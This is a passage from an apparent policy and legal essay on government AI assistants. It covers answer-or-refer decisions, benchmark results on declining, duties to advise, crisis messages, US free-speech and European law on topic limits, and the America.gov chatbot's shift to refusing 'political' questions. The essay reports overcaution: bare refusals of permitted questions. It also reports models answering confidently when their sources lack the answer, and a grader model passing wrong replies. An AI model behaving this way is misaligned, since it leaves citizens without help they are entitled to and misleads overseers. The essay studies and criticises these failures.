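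GOV.UK Chat's overall accuracy of 90% would just meet the threshold for *h* = 4 with a decent referral, and fall well short for *h* = 19. But the agency needs separate accuracy figures for each subject, because the assistant may be right 99 times in 100 about the cost of a passport and much less often about capital gains tax.

Sometimes a referral leads to another source of answers, such as a helpline that is right with probability *q*. If the helpline's right and wrong answers have the same effects as the assistant's, then *r* = *qb* − (1 − *q*)*h* and the threshold becomes *q*, so the assistant should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than the helpline. Canada's tax helpline did so badly on the auditors' questions about personal income tax that, by this test, an assistant should seldom refer such questions to it.

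Ian Murray, then the British minister for digital government, made a similar comparison when he told The Times that GOV.UK Chat was "much more accurate than the human context". Bearing & Course Advisory objects that a member of staff can ask for more details, look up the person's circumstances, or pass the case to a specialist. That is a good reason to measure *q* for the whole telephone service, including follow-up, and not just for a clerk's first reply. Waiting time also matters, because advice that arrives after a deadline may be useless.

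Clarifying questions fit into the same calculation. Suppose the assistant has a 70% chance of being right, *h* is 4 and *r* is 0.5. It should refer the user, because answering has an expected value of −0.5 and a referral is worth 0.5. If one question raises the chance to 95%, answering is worth 0.75, so the question is worth asking unless it annoys the user so much that they leave.

Partial answers are useful because an assistant can often be more certain about some parts of an answer than others. In the childcare case, the assistant could have been almost certain about the £100,000 limit and much less certain about the person's eligibility. It should have stated the limit and waited for the missing facts before saying whether the person was eligible.

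The rule treats a pound lost by one person as equal to a pound gained by another, so it ignores who bears the harm in cases like MyCity's answers on housing vouchers, where the landlord asks and the tenant is harmed. The agency also chooses the numbers, and it may underestimate harms to the public that don't appear in its own budget. The calculation can still be useful, but an agency that relies on it should at least write down its estimates and whose losses they include.

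### Whether models decline when their sources are silent

The calculation works only if an assistant can recognise when it is likely to be wrong. Research on government questions suggests that language models do this poorly without help from their designers.

Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, used a language model to write 22,066 questions and expected answers from GOV.UK pages, imitating the style of people seeking advice on online forums. They put several thousand of the questions to seven models and a sample of 500 to four more, without giving the models any documents to consult. The models declined at most 1.4% of the questions, or 1.6% when shown three sample answers. These figures are uncertain because the software that detected refusals wrongly flagged about one valid answer in 150 as a refusal.

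Each question had an answer on GOV.UK, so answering was not in itself a fault, but the models kept answering even when they were wrong. Their average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87, where 1 means that a reply matched the expected answer and covered all of it, and quality varied widely between questions. They also said far more than they needed to. Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had the highest average score, made about 17 more separate claims per reply than the expected answer contained.

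The benchmark provides little evidence about referrals. When a reply answered the question and also recommended an expert, Majithia and colleagues counted it as an answer. They also adjusted their instructions so that the expected answers would not defer to other authorities unnecessarily. These choices make accuracy easier to score, but a model would gain nothing by sensibly referring a hard case to an adviser.

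A test from Singapore comes closer to the design of a public assistant. In *Know Or Not*, Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) used 331 questions about immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving, each with a known answer. For every question, they removed the entry containing the answer and gave OpenAI's GPT-4o other entries from the same collection, so the model should have declined every time.

| What the model received | Declined | Other replies at least partly correct |
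|---|---|---|
| No documents, basic instructions | 1.8% | 24.0% |
| Five closest entries, basic instructions | 40.2% | 29.8% |
| All remaining entries, strict instructions | 49.2% | 25.0% |
| Five closest entries, strict instructions | 60.7% | 33.1% |

The strict instructions were to rely only on the supplied text and to decline if the answer was missing. Even in the best case, the model declined about 61 of every 100 questions, gave at least partly correct answers to 13, and got 26 mostly wrong. So when the sources don't contain the answer, any answer the model gives has at best about a one-in-three chance of being even partly right, which is below every threshold in the earlier table. The model was also less likely to decline when given all the remaining entries than when given five, perhaps because a larger amount of related text is more likely to contain something that resembles an answer.

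A second model may not catch these errors. Foo and colleagues had a version of Google's Gemini with web search judge the replies, and it passed 59% of those that were mostly wrong. The replies came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models may well be more reliable at declining to answer. An agency can easily test its own assistant the same way, by removing a page, asking the question that page answers, and checking the reply.

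### Duties to advise and refer

Some agencies have a legal duty to answer questions. Section 14 of the first book of Germany's Social Code gives everyone a right to advice about their rights and obligations under the Code, and the body responsible for a benefit must provide this advice. Section 15 requires designated local offices and the statutory health and care insurers to provide information on all social matters. They must name the body responsible for a benefit and answer any relevant questions of fact or law they can.

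Germany's social courts have added a remedy, the restoration claim. If someone loses a benefit because an agency failed to give proper advice, the agency must put them in the position they would have been in with proper advice, as far as the law allows. For example, it can treat a late application as though it had arrived on time. The claimant does not have to prove that an official was careless. The remedy covers silence as well as wrong answers, so it is broader than most American protections for people who rely on official advice.

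A missing referral can cost a person a lot of money, as a 2018 judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice shows. The mother of a severely disabled young man had applied to a local welfare office for basic income support. The office didn't suggest that he might qualify for a disability pension from a different body, and he went without it for years. He sued for about €50,000. The court held that when a need for pension advice is obvious, the welfare office must at least suggest that the person consult the pension insurer, even if nobody asks. It sent the case back to a lower court to decide the remaining issues.

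How German courts would treat an assistant's refusal is an open question. The agency has these duties whatever channel it uses, so a social insurer could hardly meet section 14 with an assistant that declines all advice, unless staff took over those cases. Section 15 suggests that the assistant itself should at least name the right office.

The European Code of Good Administrative Behaviour, which the European Parliament approved in 2001, applies to EU institutions. It is not legally binding, but the European Ombudsman uses it when examining complaints. Under Article 22, officials should provide the information people request on matters within their responsibility, in a clear form, and explain how to start a procedure where appropriate. If the matter is outside their responsibility, they should direct the person to the right official. If the information is confidential, they should say why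 they cannot give it. A reply of "I can't answer that" would meet none of these standards because it gives no information, referral or reason.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) recommends that agencies design automated tools to connect users with a human representative when the tool does not answer a question or is hard to use. It also recommends that agencies be open about the limits of the guidance where the law is unsettled or its application depends heavily on the facts. These recommendations are not binding, but an agency that followed them would refer users to a person in most cases where its tool would otherwise refuse.

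The quality of a referral matters as well. Kowalczyk describes a user who asked the British government's experimental system for a Scout group's latest accounts. The system said it could not answer, and suggested searching GOV.UK or looking into freedom of information requests. His proposed reply explains that anyone can see the group's total income and spending on the public charity register, and that the group's trustees can see more. The system cannot access the accounts in either case, but only the proposed reply would get the user to them. SupportGoWhere's *About Chat.Gov.SG (Beta)* explains that Singapore's new assistant does not assess eligibility and sends people to the relevant agency or application portal to confirm it. That limit is reasonable as long as each reply names the agency.

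### Messages from people in crisis

Some messages to a public assistant come from people in danger. Someone whose payments have stopped might type that they can't go on, or a woman asking about housing might mention that her husband hits her. A bare refusal is an especially bad reply in these cases, because someone who has just told a government service about the danger may conclude that it has no help to offer.

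Older phone assistants often failed in this way. In a 2016 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Adam Miner and colleagues tested assistants from Apple, Google, Samsung and Microsoft with spoken statements about suicide, abuse and rape. Apple's and Google's assistants responded to a statement about suicide with a suicide helpline. Only Microsoft's responded to a statement about rape with a sexual assault helpline, and none recognised statements about domestic violence. Current language models understand such messages far better, but a topic limit can still block a suitable reply if its designers thought only about government guidance.

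GOV.UK Chat screens questions for personal data before anything else and rejects any that contain a phone number. It would therefore reject a message from someone who wrote "I can't cope, please ring me" and added a number. Agencies should run a crisis check before every other component and have it return a fixed reply written by experts. In Britain the reply would give 999 for immediate danger and the Samaritans' number, 116 123, and in the United States it would give 988.

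Many false alarms are acceptable in such a check. Suppose that one message in 1,000 comes from someone in danger, and that the check catches all of these along with 2% of the others. About 21 people in every 1,000 would see a helpline number, and 20 of them would not need it. That would be far too many errors if the check blocked answers, but an unnecessary phone number does little harm if it appears alongside the answer. The assistant should still give the answer, because someone in despair over a stopped payment also needs to know how to get it restarted or apply for emergency help.

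Staff also need a procedure. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has a six-point plan for employees who hear a claimant talk about suicide, which includes keeping the person talking and getting a colleague to help. An assistant cannot carry out that plan, so the agency has to decide who will respond if the assistant offers to transfer the conversation, and what happens overnight.

### Who loses most from a refusal

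People who ask simple questions in standard vocabulary seldom meet a refusal. In *I'm Disabled and Married to a Foreign Single Mother*, University of Oslo researchers Simonsen, Steinstø and colleagues (2020) studied the people who do, using chat logs from Frida, the chatbot of Norway's welfare agency NAV. They found that Frida often gave inadequate replies because people did not know the welfare system well enough to ask about it. Some lacked the official words, and others could not tell whether a regulation applied to their situation. Still others had misunderstood the rules, and the worst failures occurred when the chatbot did not detect the misunderstanding.

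The title comes from a real question about whether a young disabled person married to a foreign single mother could get two kinds of child payment. Several sets of rules may apply to such a family at once, and no single stored answer is likely to cover them.

In a lecture, Verne (2022) showed an exchange in which an expectant parent asked Frida what to apply for. Frida did not understand and asked for a short question naming the benefit. The parent then asked how to get money while expecting a child, and Frida replied that the payment date depended on the benefit. The parent needed to already know the benefit's name to find out which one to claim. In *How Can I Help You?*, Verne, Steinstø and colleagues (2022) also found irrelevant answers and missing information in the logs, and concluded that how the chatbot works determines which questions people can get answered.

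Frida predates assistants built on large language models, which would probably understand that parent at once and should considerably reduce the vocabulary problem. They may do less for people who fall under several sets of rules, because an accurate answer then needs several pages and more facts, and each extra condition makes an error more likely. An agency that sets one accuracy threshold for everyone will therefore refuse these people more often, although they may need help most.

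Language creates a similar problem. GOV.UK Chat supports only English, and Which? reports that the government has held back translation because it cannot yet guarantee accuracy. In Big Issue's *Government launches new AI chatbot*, the head of a children's charity says this shuts out people who speak English as a second language and often need extra help to claim benefits. SupportGoWhere instead warns users that official Singaporean terms may not translate perfectly.

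The decision rule helps explain why the British choice is questionable. Take a question with *h* = 4 and a translated answer that is 85% likely to be right. For someone who can easily phone an English-speaking adviser, a referral is worth 0.5 and the threshold is 0.90, so the assistant should refer. For someone who cannot use the phone line, a referral is worth nothing and the threshold falls to 0.80, so the assistant should answer. Withholding the translation protects people who can phone but leaves those who cannot worse off. Many of the latter will turn to a consumer chatbot, which will translate without any official check.

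Better translation would still leave some people out. In *Generative AI for Reducing Language and Administrative Barriers for Immigrants*, Blix and Crivellari interviewed 12 immigrants in Norway, surveyed 55 more and spoke to staff at NAV, the welfare agency, in 2025. Participants valued AI for translating and simplifying official language, but those who used it mostly had moderate or high digital skills. The survey recruited people through Facebook groups, language cafés and voluntary organisations, so it probably missed many of the most isolated. NAV staff said they used an interpreter in 90 to 95% of first meetings. A referral to a helpline is of very little use to people who rely on interpreters unless the agency puts an interpreter on the line.

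## What free-speech law says about an assistant that will not discuss a subject

Whether a government AI assistant's refusal to discuss a subject counts as censorship under American law depends on whose speech the agency has restricted. The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge private people's freedom of speech, but courts do not apply that rule to the government's own speech. A user's question to the assistant is private speech, and the reply is at least arguably the agency's own.

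Free-speech law strongly protects a person's right to ask a question. In *Little v. Llano County* (Duncan, 2025), a case about library books, Judge James Ho wrote in a concurrence that the government may decline to answer "but the citizen gets to ask". He was quoting his own earlier dissent in the case of Priscilla Villarreal, a Texan jailed for requesting information from officials. If an agency punished people for typing a forbidden question, they would have a strong legal claim. A refusal to answer is harder to challenge, because the agency lets the person ask and withholds only the answer.

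### When the government is the speaker

The Supreme Court has distinguished government speech from private speech in cases about park monuments, licence plates and a flagpole. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), a Utah city displayed donated monuments in a park, including one of the Ten Commandments, but refused one from Summum, a religious group. The Court held that the city was speaking when it chose which monuments to display, so it did not have to treat donors equally. In *Walker v. Texas Division, Sons of Confederate Veterans* (2015), private groups proposed designs for Texas licence plates, but a state board approved each one. The Court held that the plates were therefore the state's speech, and Texas could reject a design it disliked.

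Boston lost the third case, *Shurtleff v. City of Boston* (2022). For years the city had let private groups raise flags outside City Hall, and the employee in charge never looked at the flags beforehand. Then it refused a Christian flag. The Court held that the flags were private speech because the city had no meaningful role in choosing them. The refusal was therefore viewpoint discrimination, treating speech on the same subject differently because of the opinion it expresses.

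In *Shurtleff*, the Court considered the history of the kind of expression at issue, who the public would think was speaking, and how much the government had shaped the message. On all three, an assistant's replies look like the agency's speech. Officials have long answered the public's questions, the assistant carries the agency's name, and staff choose its documents and write its instructions.

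One argument against treating an assistant's replies as government speech is that nobody in government reads them before the user does, and assistants contradict themselves, as MyCity did over housing vouchers. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Court refused to treat registered trademarks as government speech, partly because the government would then be "babbling prodigiously and incoherently". But private businesses had written those trademarks. Since no private person writes an assistant's reply, it is hard to identify a speaker other than the agency.

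An agency speaking for itself can take one side and leave out the other. Duncan describes a case in which an Illinois agency kept a pamphlet about asbestos on the beaches out of its park display racks, and another in which a town refused to put a link on its website. The agency and the town both won. By the same reasoning, an assistant could refer users to several advice charities and never mention one that criticises the agency. Other laws still apply, including the constitutional ban on establishing a religion and the statutes on how agencies make decisions.

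### PETA v. Tabak

An agency is in a weaker position when it filters what other people say. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US agency for biomedical research, posts news on Facebook and Instagram, where the public can comment. Its guidelines prohibited "off-topic posts". NIH lacked the staff to read every comment, so it enforced the rule with keyword lists, and the platforms automatically hid any comment that contained a listed word.

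In September 2021 the Facebook list included "animal", "monkey", "mouse", "cruel", "torture", "PETA" (an animal rights organisation) and the surnames of two scientists who had experimented on monkeys. It also contained swear words, drug terms and parts of web addresses. The Instagram list had "experiment", "hurt", "stop" and "test". Madeline Krasno, an animal rights advocate, commented under a picture of a cell infected with Covid-19 that it was time for "an open conversation about all the animal testing you fund". The filter hid her comment, and would presumably also have hidden one asking where to get a Covid test.

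PETA, Krasno and another advocate sued. Three months later, NIH removed "PETA" and some campaign hashtags from the lists, and a trial judge upheld the rest. The federal appeals court in Washington unanimously reversed that decision in July 2024 in *People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals v. Tabak*, with Judge Garcia (2024) writing the opinion.

The court first decided that the comment threads were a limited public forum, a government space opened to private speakers for certain subjects only. PETA argued that NIH had opened them for general discussion, since many irrelevant comments stayed up. If so, NIH would have needed a very strong justification for any rule about content. The judges disagreed with PETA because NIH had published rules in advance and made a real, if inconsistent, effort to enforce them. In a limited public forum, an agency may restrict subjects if its rule is reasonable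 given the forum's purpose and neutral between viewpoints.

NIH could legitimately require comments to be relevant to each post, but its rule was unreasonable, partly because many of its posts were about research on animals. One post showed the eye of an anaesthetised zebrafish, and the filter would have hidden a comment saying that testing on zebrafish is cruel. NIH's lawyer conceded that this comment would be on topic.

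NIH had also never defined "off-topic" for the public or for its moderators, who relied on experience. Many posts featured a scientist who regularly experimented on animals but had not done so in the study described. Reasonable people could disagree about whether criticism of that scientist's other work was off-topic.

The filter hid any comment that contained a blocked word, regardless of context, even if the comment was long and relevant. Staff did not restore comments hidden by mistake or routinely review the list of words. Users usually received no notice, and on Facebook a hidden comment remained visible to the person who wrote it, who had little reason to suspect anything. People had almost no way to ask NIH to restore a comment.

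Finally, the keyword list disadvantaged people who wanted NIH to stop funding animal experiments, since they were the most likely to write "cruel" or "torture". The judges treated this as further evidence that the rule was unreasonable, but did not decide whether the keywords amounted to viewpoint discrimination.

Garcia took the demand for "objective, workable standards" from *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018). Minnesota had banned "political" badges and other insignia at polling places. The Supreme Court accepted that a state could keep campaigning away from voters, but struck down the ban because officials had no sensible way of deciding what counted as political. A rule telling an assistant to refuse "political" questions is just as vague. But *Mansky* protected what voters wore, and a court might not extend it to the output of an agency's software. The standard is still useful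 for drafting a topic limit. Drafters can test a rule by giving it to two staff members with 20 borderline questions and seeing how often they agree.

The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, also called *People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals v. Tabak*, supports the result but warns about its effects. It argues that courts should allow for the volume of online comments, which makes correction by hand unrealistic, and that agencies facing such lawsuits may turn comments off. The risk of a shutdown applies to assistants too, since no agency has to offer one. The argument about volume is weaker for assistants, because a language model already processes every question.

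### Krasno v. Mnookin

Krasno, who had once looked after monkeys in a laboratory at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, brought a separate case against officials there. The university had filtered words such as "lab", "cruelty", "primates" and "shame on", and claimed the right to remove any content "for any reason". It also restricted her Instagram account for four months, hiding her comments unless staff approved them. When she sued, she was the only person it had restricted.

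Krasno won in August 2025, by two judges to one. In *Madeline Krasno v. Jennifer Mnookin*, Judge Pryor (2025) held that the university's off-topic rule was unreasonable, for much the same reasons as NIH's, and that it discriminated by viewpoint. The university admitted hiding a relevant comment that Krasno had left under a post about a dog receiving cancer treatment at its veterinary hospital. In it, she contrasted the compassion shown to the dog with the treatment of animals in the university's laboratories. But two comments in which she had disguised the banned words with odd spacing and spelling remained visible.

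The majority also rejected the idea that the comments were the university's own speech. Comments appeared without any decision by staff, and the university used the filters to remove a few words, not to choose a message. If staff had read every comment and published only those that suited the university, the comments might have counted as its speech.

Judge Frank Easterbrook, dissenting, compared the university's Facebook page to its alumni magazine, whose editor can print some letters and reject others, and could give staff a rule against letters about animal research. He saw no reason why the university should lose that freedom by moving to Facebook or by letting software apply its rules. He thought Boston lost *Shurtleff* because it had no policy on flags, whereas the university had one on comments. He predicted that the university might respond by closing its comment sections or vetting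 every comment. The majority replied that his view would let any agency escape review of a speech restriction simply by adopting one. That seems right for comments signed by private people, but Easterbrook's argument applies much better to an assistant's replies, since staff shape them from the start and nobody else signs them.

The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation that filed a brief supporting Krasno, says on its *Krasno v. Mnookin* case page that public institutions increasingly use keyword blocking to suppress criticism.

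### Three words in a list of risk factors

Gordon Schiff and Celeste Royce, two doctors at Harvard Medical School, had each written for PSNet, a federal website on patient safety. On 31 January 2025, the deadline that led to *Doctors for America v. OPM*, staff searched the site for words that might conflict with the president's order on "gender ideology" and removed about 20 items, including an article by each doctor. Schiff's article on suicide included LGBTQ people in a list of high-risk groups. Royce's article on endometriosis, a painful condition of the tissue that lines the womb, ended by noting that it can occur in transgender people.

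The agency offered to restore the articles if their authors deleted the listed words, three of them in Schiff's case. Schiff refused. Royce suggested a different sentence, which officials first accepted and then rejected. In *Schiff v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2025), Judge Leo Sorokin recorded that the government agreed PSNet was a limited public forum and admitted at the hearing that it had discriminated by viewpoint. On 23 May 2025 he ordered the government to restore the articles.

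The government complied within days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, and in September the judge refused to dismiss the case as over because the agency had not shown that it would not do the same again. The parties settled on 18 February 2026. The ACLU, which represented the doctors, reports in *Medical Researchers Win Permanent Restoration of Research on Federal Website* (2026) that the government must keep the articles up and may not remove others from PSNet on the basis of the order or the OPM memo.

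The concession about the forum matters because a government that contested the point could reasonably have argued that the collection was its own speech. Editors working for the agency had selected and revised every article on PSNet, much as Pleasant Grove had selected its monuments. The doctors could have replied that each article carried a notice that it did not represent the agency's views. Sorokin did not have to decide the question, and the settlement set no precedent.

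The same problem could arise for an assistant whose collection included signed articles by outside experts. Software that removed every article containing a particular word would affect those experts as well as the people asking questions, and the experts would have the stronger claim.

### Readers in libraries

On the day Sorokin ruled, 17 judges of the appeal court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi decided *Little v. Llano County*. Officials in a rural Texas county had removed 17 books from its public library after complaints. They included *Larry the Farting Leprechaun*, histories of racism and stories about transgender teenagers. Seven library users sued, and a trial judge found that the officials had probably acted to limit access to views the complainants disliked.

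The appeal court dismissed the free-speech claims for two reasons, and only the first had a majority. Ten judges held that the constitutional right to receive information does not let a reader challenge a library's choice of books. In earlier cases, people had used that right to stop the government from interfering with what others sent or told them, for instance by holding up their post, but not to demand information from the government itself. The judges added that if readers could challenge removals, they could also challenge decisions not to buy, and that courts could not reliably tell whether a library disliked a book's opinions or judged the book unsuitable. Anyone who wanted the books could still buy or borrow them elsewhere.

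Duncan's second reason was that choosing books is government speech, because a library tells the public which books are worth reading. Only seven of the 17 judges joined that part, so it is not a holding of the court. Seven others dissented and accused the majority of approving politically motivated censorship. They relied on *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982), in which a badly divided Supreme Court considered the removal of books from a school library. Even Justice William Rehnquist, who voted for the school board in *Pico*, accepted that officials may not choose library books in a narrowly partisan way.

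The Supreme Court declined to review the Llano case in December 2025 (Kelly Jensen, *The Court Case in Oregon That Could Have Book Censorship Repercussions*, 2026). The Court did not endorse the ruling by declining to review it, and other courts disagree with the ruling. In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers Iowa held that the public would not see the choice of books in a school library as government speech.

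Florida may produce the next important decision. In *Penguin Random House LLC v. Gibson* (2025), a judge in the Middle District of Florida ruled for publishers and authors who had challenged the state's law on school library books. Jensen's *The Blueprint of Censorship In 2026 Is Florida, Right Now* (2025) reports that Florida's appeal relies heavily on the Llano decision. The same appeals court also has a case about a children's book in which two male penguins raise a chick. Law360's *11th Circ. Urged To Undo School's Ban On Penguins Book* reports that the book's authors accuse the trial judge of inventing a new exception for governments.

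In October 2026 that court ruled that school board members must answer lawyers' questions about why they removed books (Waagmeester, 2026, *School board members can be deposed for removing library books*). The ruling suggests that motives can matter, since the answers would otherwise be of little use as evidence. A federal judge in Virginia has also halted book removals at schools run by the Defense Department. Law360's *DOD Book Ban Injunction Will Follow Transferring Students* reports that the order now protects the students who sued, whichever of those schools they attend. These are school cases, and adults using a public library or an assistant may not have the same rights as pupils.

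In *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made some federal money for internet access conditional on libraries installing filters against obscene and other illegal images. The filters blocked some harmless websites by mistake, but an adult could ask a librarian to unblock a site or switch the filter off. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who agreed only with the result, suggested that a library unable to do this might face a new challenge. Garcia contrasted the libraries with NIH's comment threads, where nobody could get a filter lifted. Most assistants, like those threads, give users no way to get a block lifted. An agency could offer a protection closer to the library's by adding a button that sends a blocked question to a staff member who can release the answer.

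### Critics of the doctrine

Many scholars think courts let governments claim private speech as their own too easily. Caroline Mala Corbin, in *Mixed Speech* (2008), argued that some expression, such as specialty licence plates, is both governmental and private, and that courts should examine restrictions on it closely instead of forcing it into one category. Helen Norton, in *The Measure of Government Speech* (2008), would allow the government-speech defence only when the government makes clear that it is the speaker, since voters can't otherwise hold it responsible. Some judges share the concern, including Justice Samuel Alito, who in *Matal* called the doctrine essential but "susceptible to dangerous misuse".

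Its defenders reply that a government must be able to choose its words. The Supreme Court observed in *Summum* that a strict rule of neutrality would have required the United States to balance the Statue of Liberty with a "Statue of Autocracy". A health agency's assistant likewise must be free to explain why vaccines are safe without presenting the opposite view as equally sound. Easterbrook, quoting *Shurtleff*, adds that the ballot box is the main check on what a government says.

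This is a good reason to reject a general duty of neutrality, but a poor defence of silent limits. Anybody walking through a park can see which monuments the city chose, and can complain or vote accordingly. A person who asks an assistant about a subject and gets a vague apology does not know that anyone chose to exclude it. Under Norton's condition, an agency could claim a topic limit as its own speech only if it had openly announced the limit. American courts have not adopted that condition.

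### Three kinds of refusal

A research agency might have an assistant that answers questions about the agency's work, including its rules on animal experiments. The agency could restrict discussion of those experiments in three ways, and the legal position differs for each.

An agency's assistant could refuse to discuss a subject with anyone. This is the most likely kind of limit and the hardest to challenge on free-speech grounds, because the agency is deciding what it will talk about and treats critics and supporters alike. Forum law fits badly because the user is addressing only the agency, whereas other readers could see a comment under an NIH post. The Supreme Court held in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984) that the Constitution does not oblige officials to listen. In *Houchins v. KQED* (1978), three of the seven justices who took part found no constitutional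 right to information in the government's hands, and a fourth agreed.

Even so, no precedent settles the matter, because none of these cases involved an assistant. The Llano majority binds judges in only three states, its discussion of government speech does not bind even those judges, and all the library cases concern books by private authors. The majority's argument that a reader can buy a missing book from a shop is also weaker here, because an agency may be the only reliable source on its own rules. If the rules are still on its website, a judge will probably consider that sufficient. If the agency has deleted the page as well, a user could argue that no alternative exists, though the Administrative Procedure Act would probably offer a better claim than the First Amendment. A user would have the most sympathetic free-speech case if officials had imposed the limit to help their own party,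 because even Rehnquist thought such partisanship went too far.

The assistant could instead refuse only critical phrasings. It might answer "How does the agency regulate animal experiments?" but block "Why does the agency pay people to torture monkeys?", although both questions are within scope and the same page answers them. The agency would argue that it may choose which questions to answer. The user would reply that the agency had used the guardrail to screen her words, not its own, and had denied her a public service because of her opinion. The Supreme Court has long held, notably in *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), that the government may not withhold a benefit because of someone's protected speech, even if the person has no right to that benefit. The user's claim is new, but it is a good one, and *Tabak* and *Krasno* also support it.

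Intent would be hard to prove. Sorokin relied on an earlier decision that describes viewpoint discrimination as a deliberate preference for one opinion. Perhaps nobody at the agency wanted to block critics. A model trained to avoid abusive language might flag the word "torture", or it might treat the two questions differently by chance. A rule against abuse is probably lawful if it applies equally to people who abuse the agency's opponents. But once staff know that a check mostly blocks critics and leave it unchanged, the bias begins to look deliberate.

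Finally, the agency could suspend users who criticise it, which would give a user the strongest claim of the three. Government speech is no defence here, because the agency is punishing the user for her own speech. She would have to show that her criticism was protected, that losing the service would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the agency suspended her because of the criticism. The agency could still suspend people for a neutral reason, such as repeated attempts to break the assistant's safeguards, if it treated its supporters the same way.

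A plaintiff with a strong claim may still get no remedy. The university had lifted the restriction on Krasno's account before the courts ruled, and Pryor held that the states' constitutional immunity from lawsuits prevented a declaration about a past restriction. The trial judge had also found the individual officials immune from damages. Krasno got a ruling against the off-topic rule and its filters, but not on the four months when the university had singled her out.

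### The right to receive information in Europe

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and 45 other countries, looks more promising for people who want an answer. Article 10 protects the freedom "to receive and impart information and ideas without interference by public authority". For a long time, the European Court of Human Rights interpreted Article 10 in much the same way as the Llano majority interprets the First Amendment. In *Leander v. Sweden* (1987), it held that Article 10 stops a government from blocking information that others want to pass on, but that it did not oblige Sweden to hand over information from its own files.

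The court partly departed from that position in *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary* (2016). A human rights group was studying whether Hungarian police kept appointing the same defence lawyers for people who could not afford one. It asked police departments for the names of the appointed lawyers and the number of times each was appointed. Two departments refused, and the Hungarian courts sided with them, ruling that the names were personal data. The European court held that the refusals breached Article 10.

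It did not create a general right to official information. A right can arise where a court has already ordered disclosure, or where a person needs the information in order to exercise freedom of expression. In the second situation, the judges consider four things:

- **Purpose.** The person must need the information to contribute to public debate, for example through journalism.
- **Subject.** The information must be of public interest.
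- **Role.** The court gives particular weight to requests from journalists, campaign groups and others who act as public watchdogs.
- **Availability.** It counts in the person's favour if the authority already has the information to hand.

Most people who use a public assistant would fail the first and third of these criteria. A father who asks whether he can claim a childcare benefit wants the answer for himself, and he is not a watchdog. The European test therefore gives the least help to the people who depend on an assistant most often. It suits a journalist who asks how often an agency's helpline gives wrong answers, especially if the agency already has the figures. She would still have to persuade the court that the assistant's refusal was a refusal by the agency, even though she could have asked the press office.

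In Britain she would face a further obstacle. In *Kennedy v Charity Commission* (2014), most of the Supreme Court justices thought that Article 10 gave no right to obtain information from public authorities. *Kennedy* came two years before the Hungarian case, but lower courts will probably follow it until the Supreme Court revisits the question. A freedom of information request would serve her better, because a British agency must normally answer one within 20 working days and give its reasons if it refuses.

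## Political and contested questions

American free-speech law largely lets an agency decide which subjects its own assistant will discuss. This matters most for political subjects, because the officials who set the limits may also gain from them. America.gov, the US government's assistant, became the best-known example within hours of its launch.

### The launch of America.gov

President Trump unveiled America.gov on Tuesday 29 September 2026 as a single place to ask for anything the federal government provides. Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb, led the project as the government's chief design officer, a post Trump had created by an order published in the Federal Register (2025). The site's assistant uses Gemini, from Google, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI.

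For now, America.gov only gives information. The administration plans to let people complete forms and renewals through it from 2027, Oberoi reports. At the launch, Trump signed an order requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with the site (Robles, 2026, *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door*). The administration's description of the platform includes the aim that people should "receive accurate answers" (quoted in Tech Times UK, 2026, *Trump's New AI Chatbot Challenges His Viral Claims*).

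Reporters immediately tried the assistant on claims that Trump often makes, and its answers contradicted many of them. In *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, Weissert (2026) and two Associated Press colleagues report that the assistant told them fraud had not changed the 2020 result, recent global warming comes largely from human emissions, and the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. In *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, Legum (2026) asked about Trump's claim that tens of thousands of farms and ranches went bankrupt under President Biden. The assistant said there were 139 bankruptcies in 2023 under Chapter 12, the procedure for family farmers. Farms can fail in other ways, so that figure alone does not disprove the claim, but it is far below tens of thousands.

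The chatbot then stopped giving some of those answers. The table shows what each person saw. Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) summarises the findings of Daniel Dale, CNN's fact-checker, and The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) carries the report by the news agency AFP.

| When | Who asked | Subject | Response |
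|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, during Trump's speech | Associated Press | The 2020 election | Refused as a "political" question, after an earlier answer |
| Tuesday, during or soon after the speech | Associated Press | Trump's impeachments and felony convictions | Refused in the same way |
| Tuesday afternoon | Legum | Grocery prices | Refused, after an answer that morning |
| Tuesday evening | Legum | Similar factual claims | Answered again |
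| Wednesday, about 9:15 a.m. | Lotz | The 2020 election, the Capitol attack, Barack Obama's birthplace | Refused |
| Wednesday | Lotz's colleague in Arkansas | The 2020 election | Answered: Biden won |
| Wednesday | Dale | The 2020 election; whether Trump inherited record inflation | Refused both |
| Wednesday | AFP | Fraud in 2020; whether inflation under Biden was the worst ever | Refused the first, answered the second |
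| Wednesday afternoon | Lotz | Her three subjects from the morning | Answered |

The assistant did not completely stop correcting the president. On Wednesday it still told AFP that official price data did not show record inflation under Biden, although it had refused to answer Dale on much the same subject. The two questions were worded differently and may have been asked at different times, and either could explain why the responses differed.

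### Who changed it, if anyone did

Several headlines went further than the evidence. According to the headline on Weissert's report in Fortune, the White House made the chatbot stop answering, but the report establishes only that the answers changed. Legum called the change censorship. Dale wrote more carefully that the administration "appears to have changed" the chatbot, and AFP considered it unclear whether anybody had altered the settings. None of them had an instruction, a log or an official's account of a change.

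The White House did not provide one. Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026) reports that the White House first responded on launch day, when Dale asked about the corrections. In an unsigned email, it told him that America.gov would "continue to be updated" with more features and the most accurate federal information. Lotz received a similar statement on Wednesday. "Updated" could be a hint or a stock phrase. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying and shared technology, did not immediately reply when Lotz asked about the assistant's guardrails.

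Four explanations are plausible, and more than one may be right:

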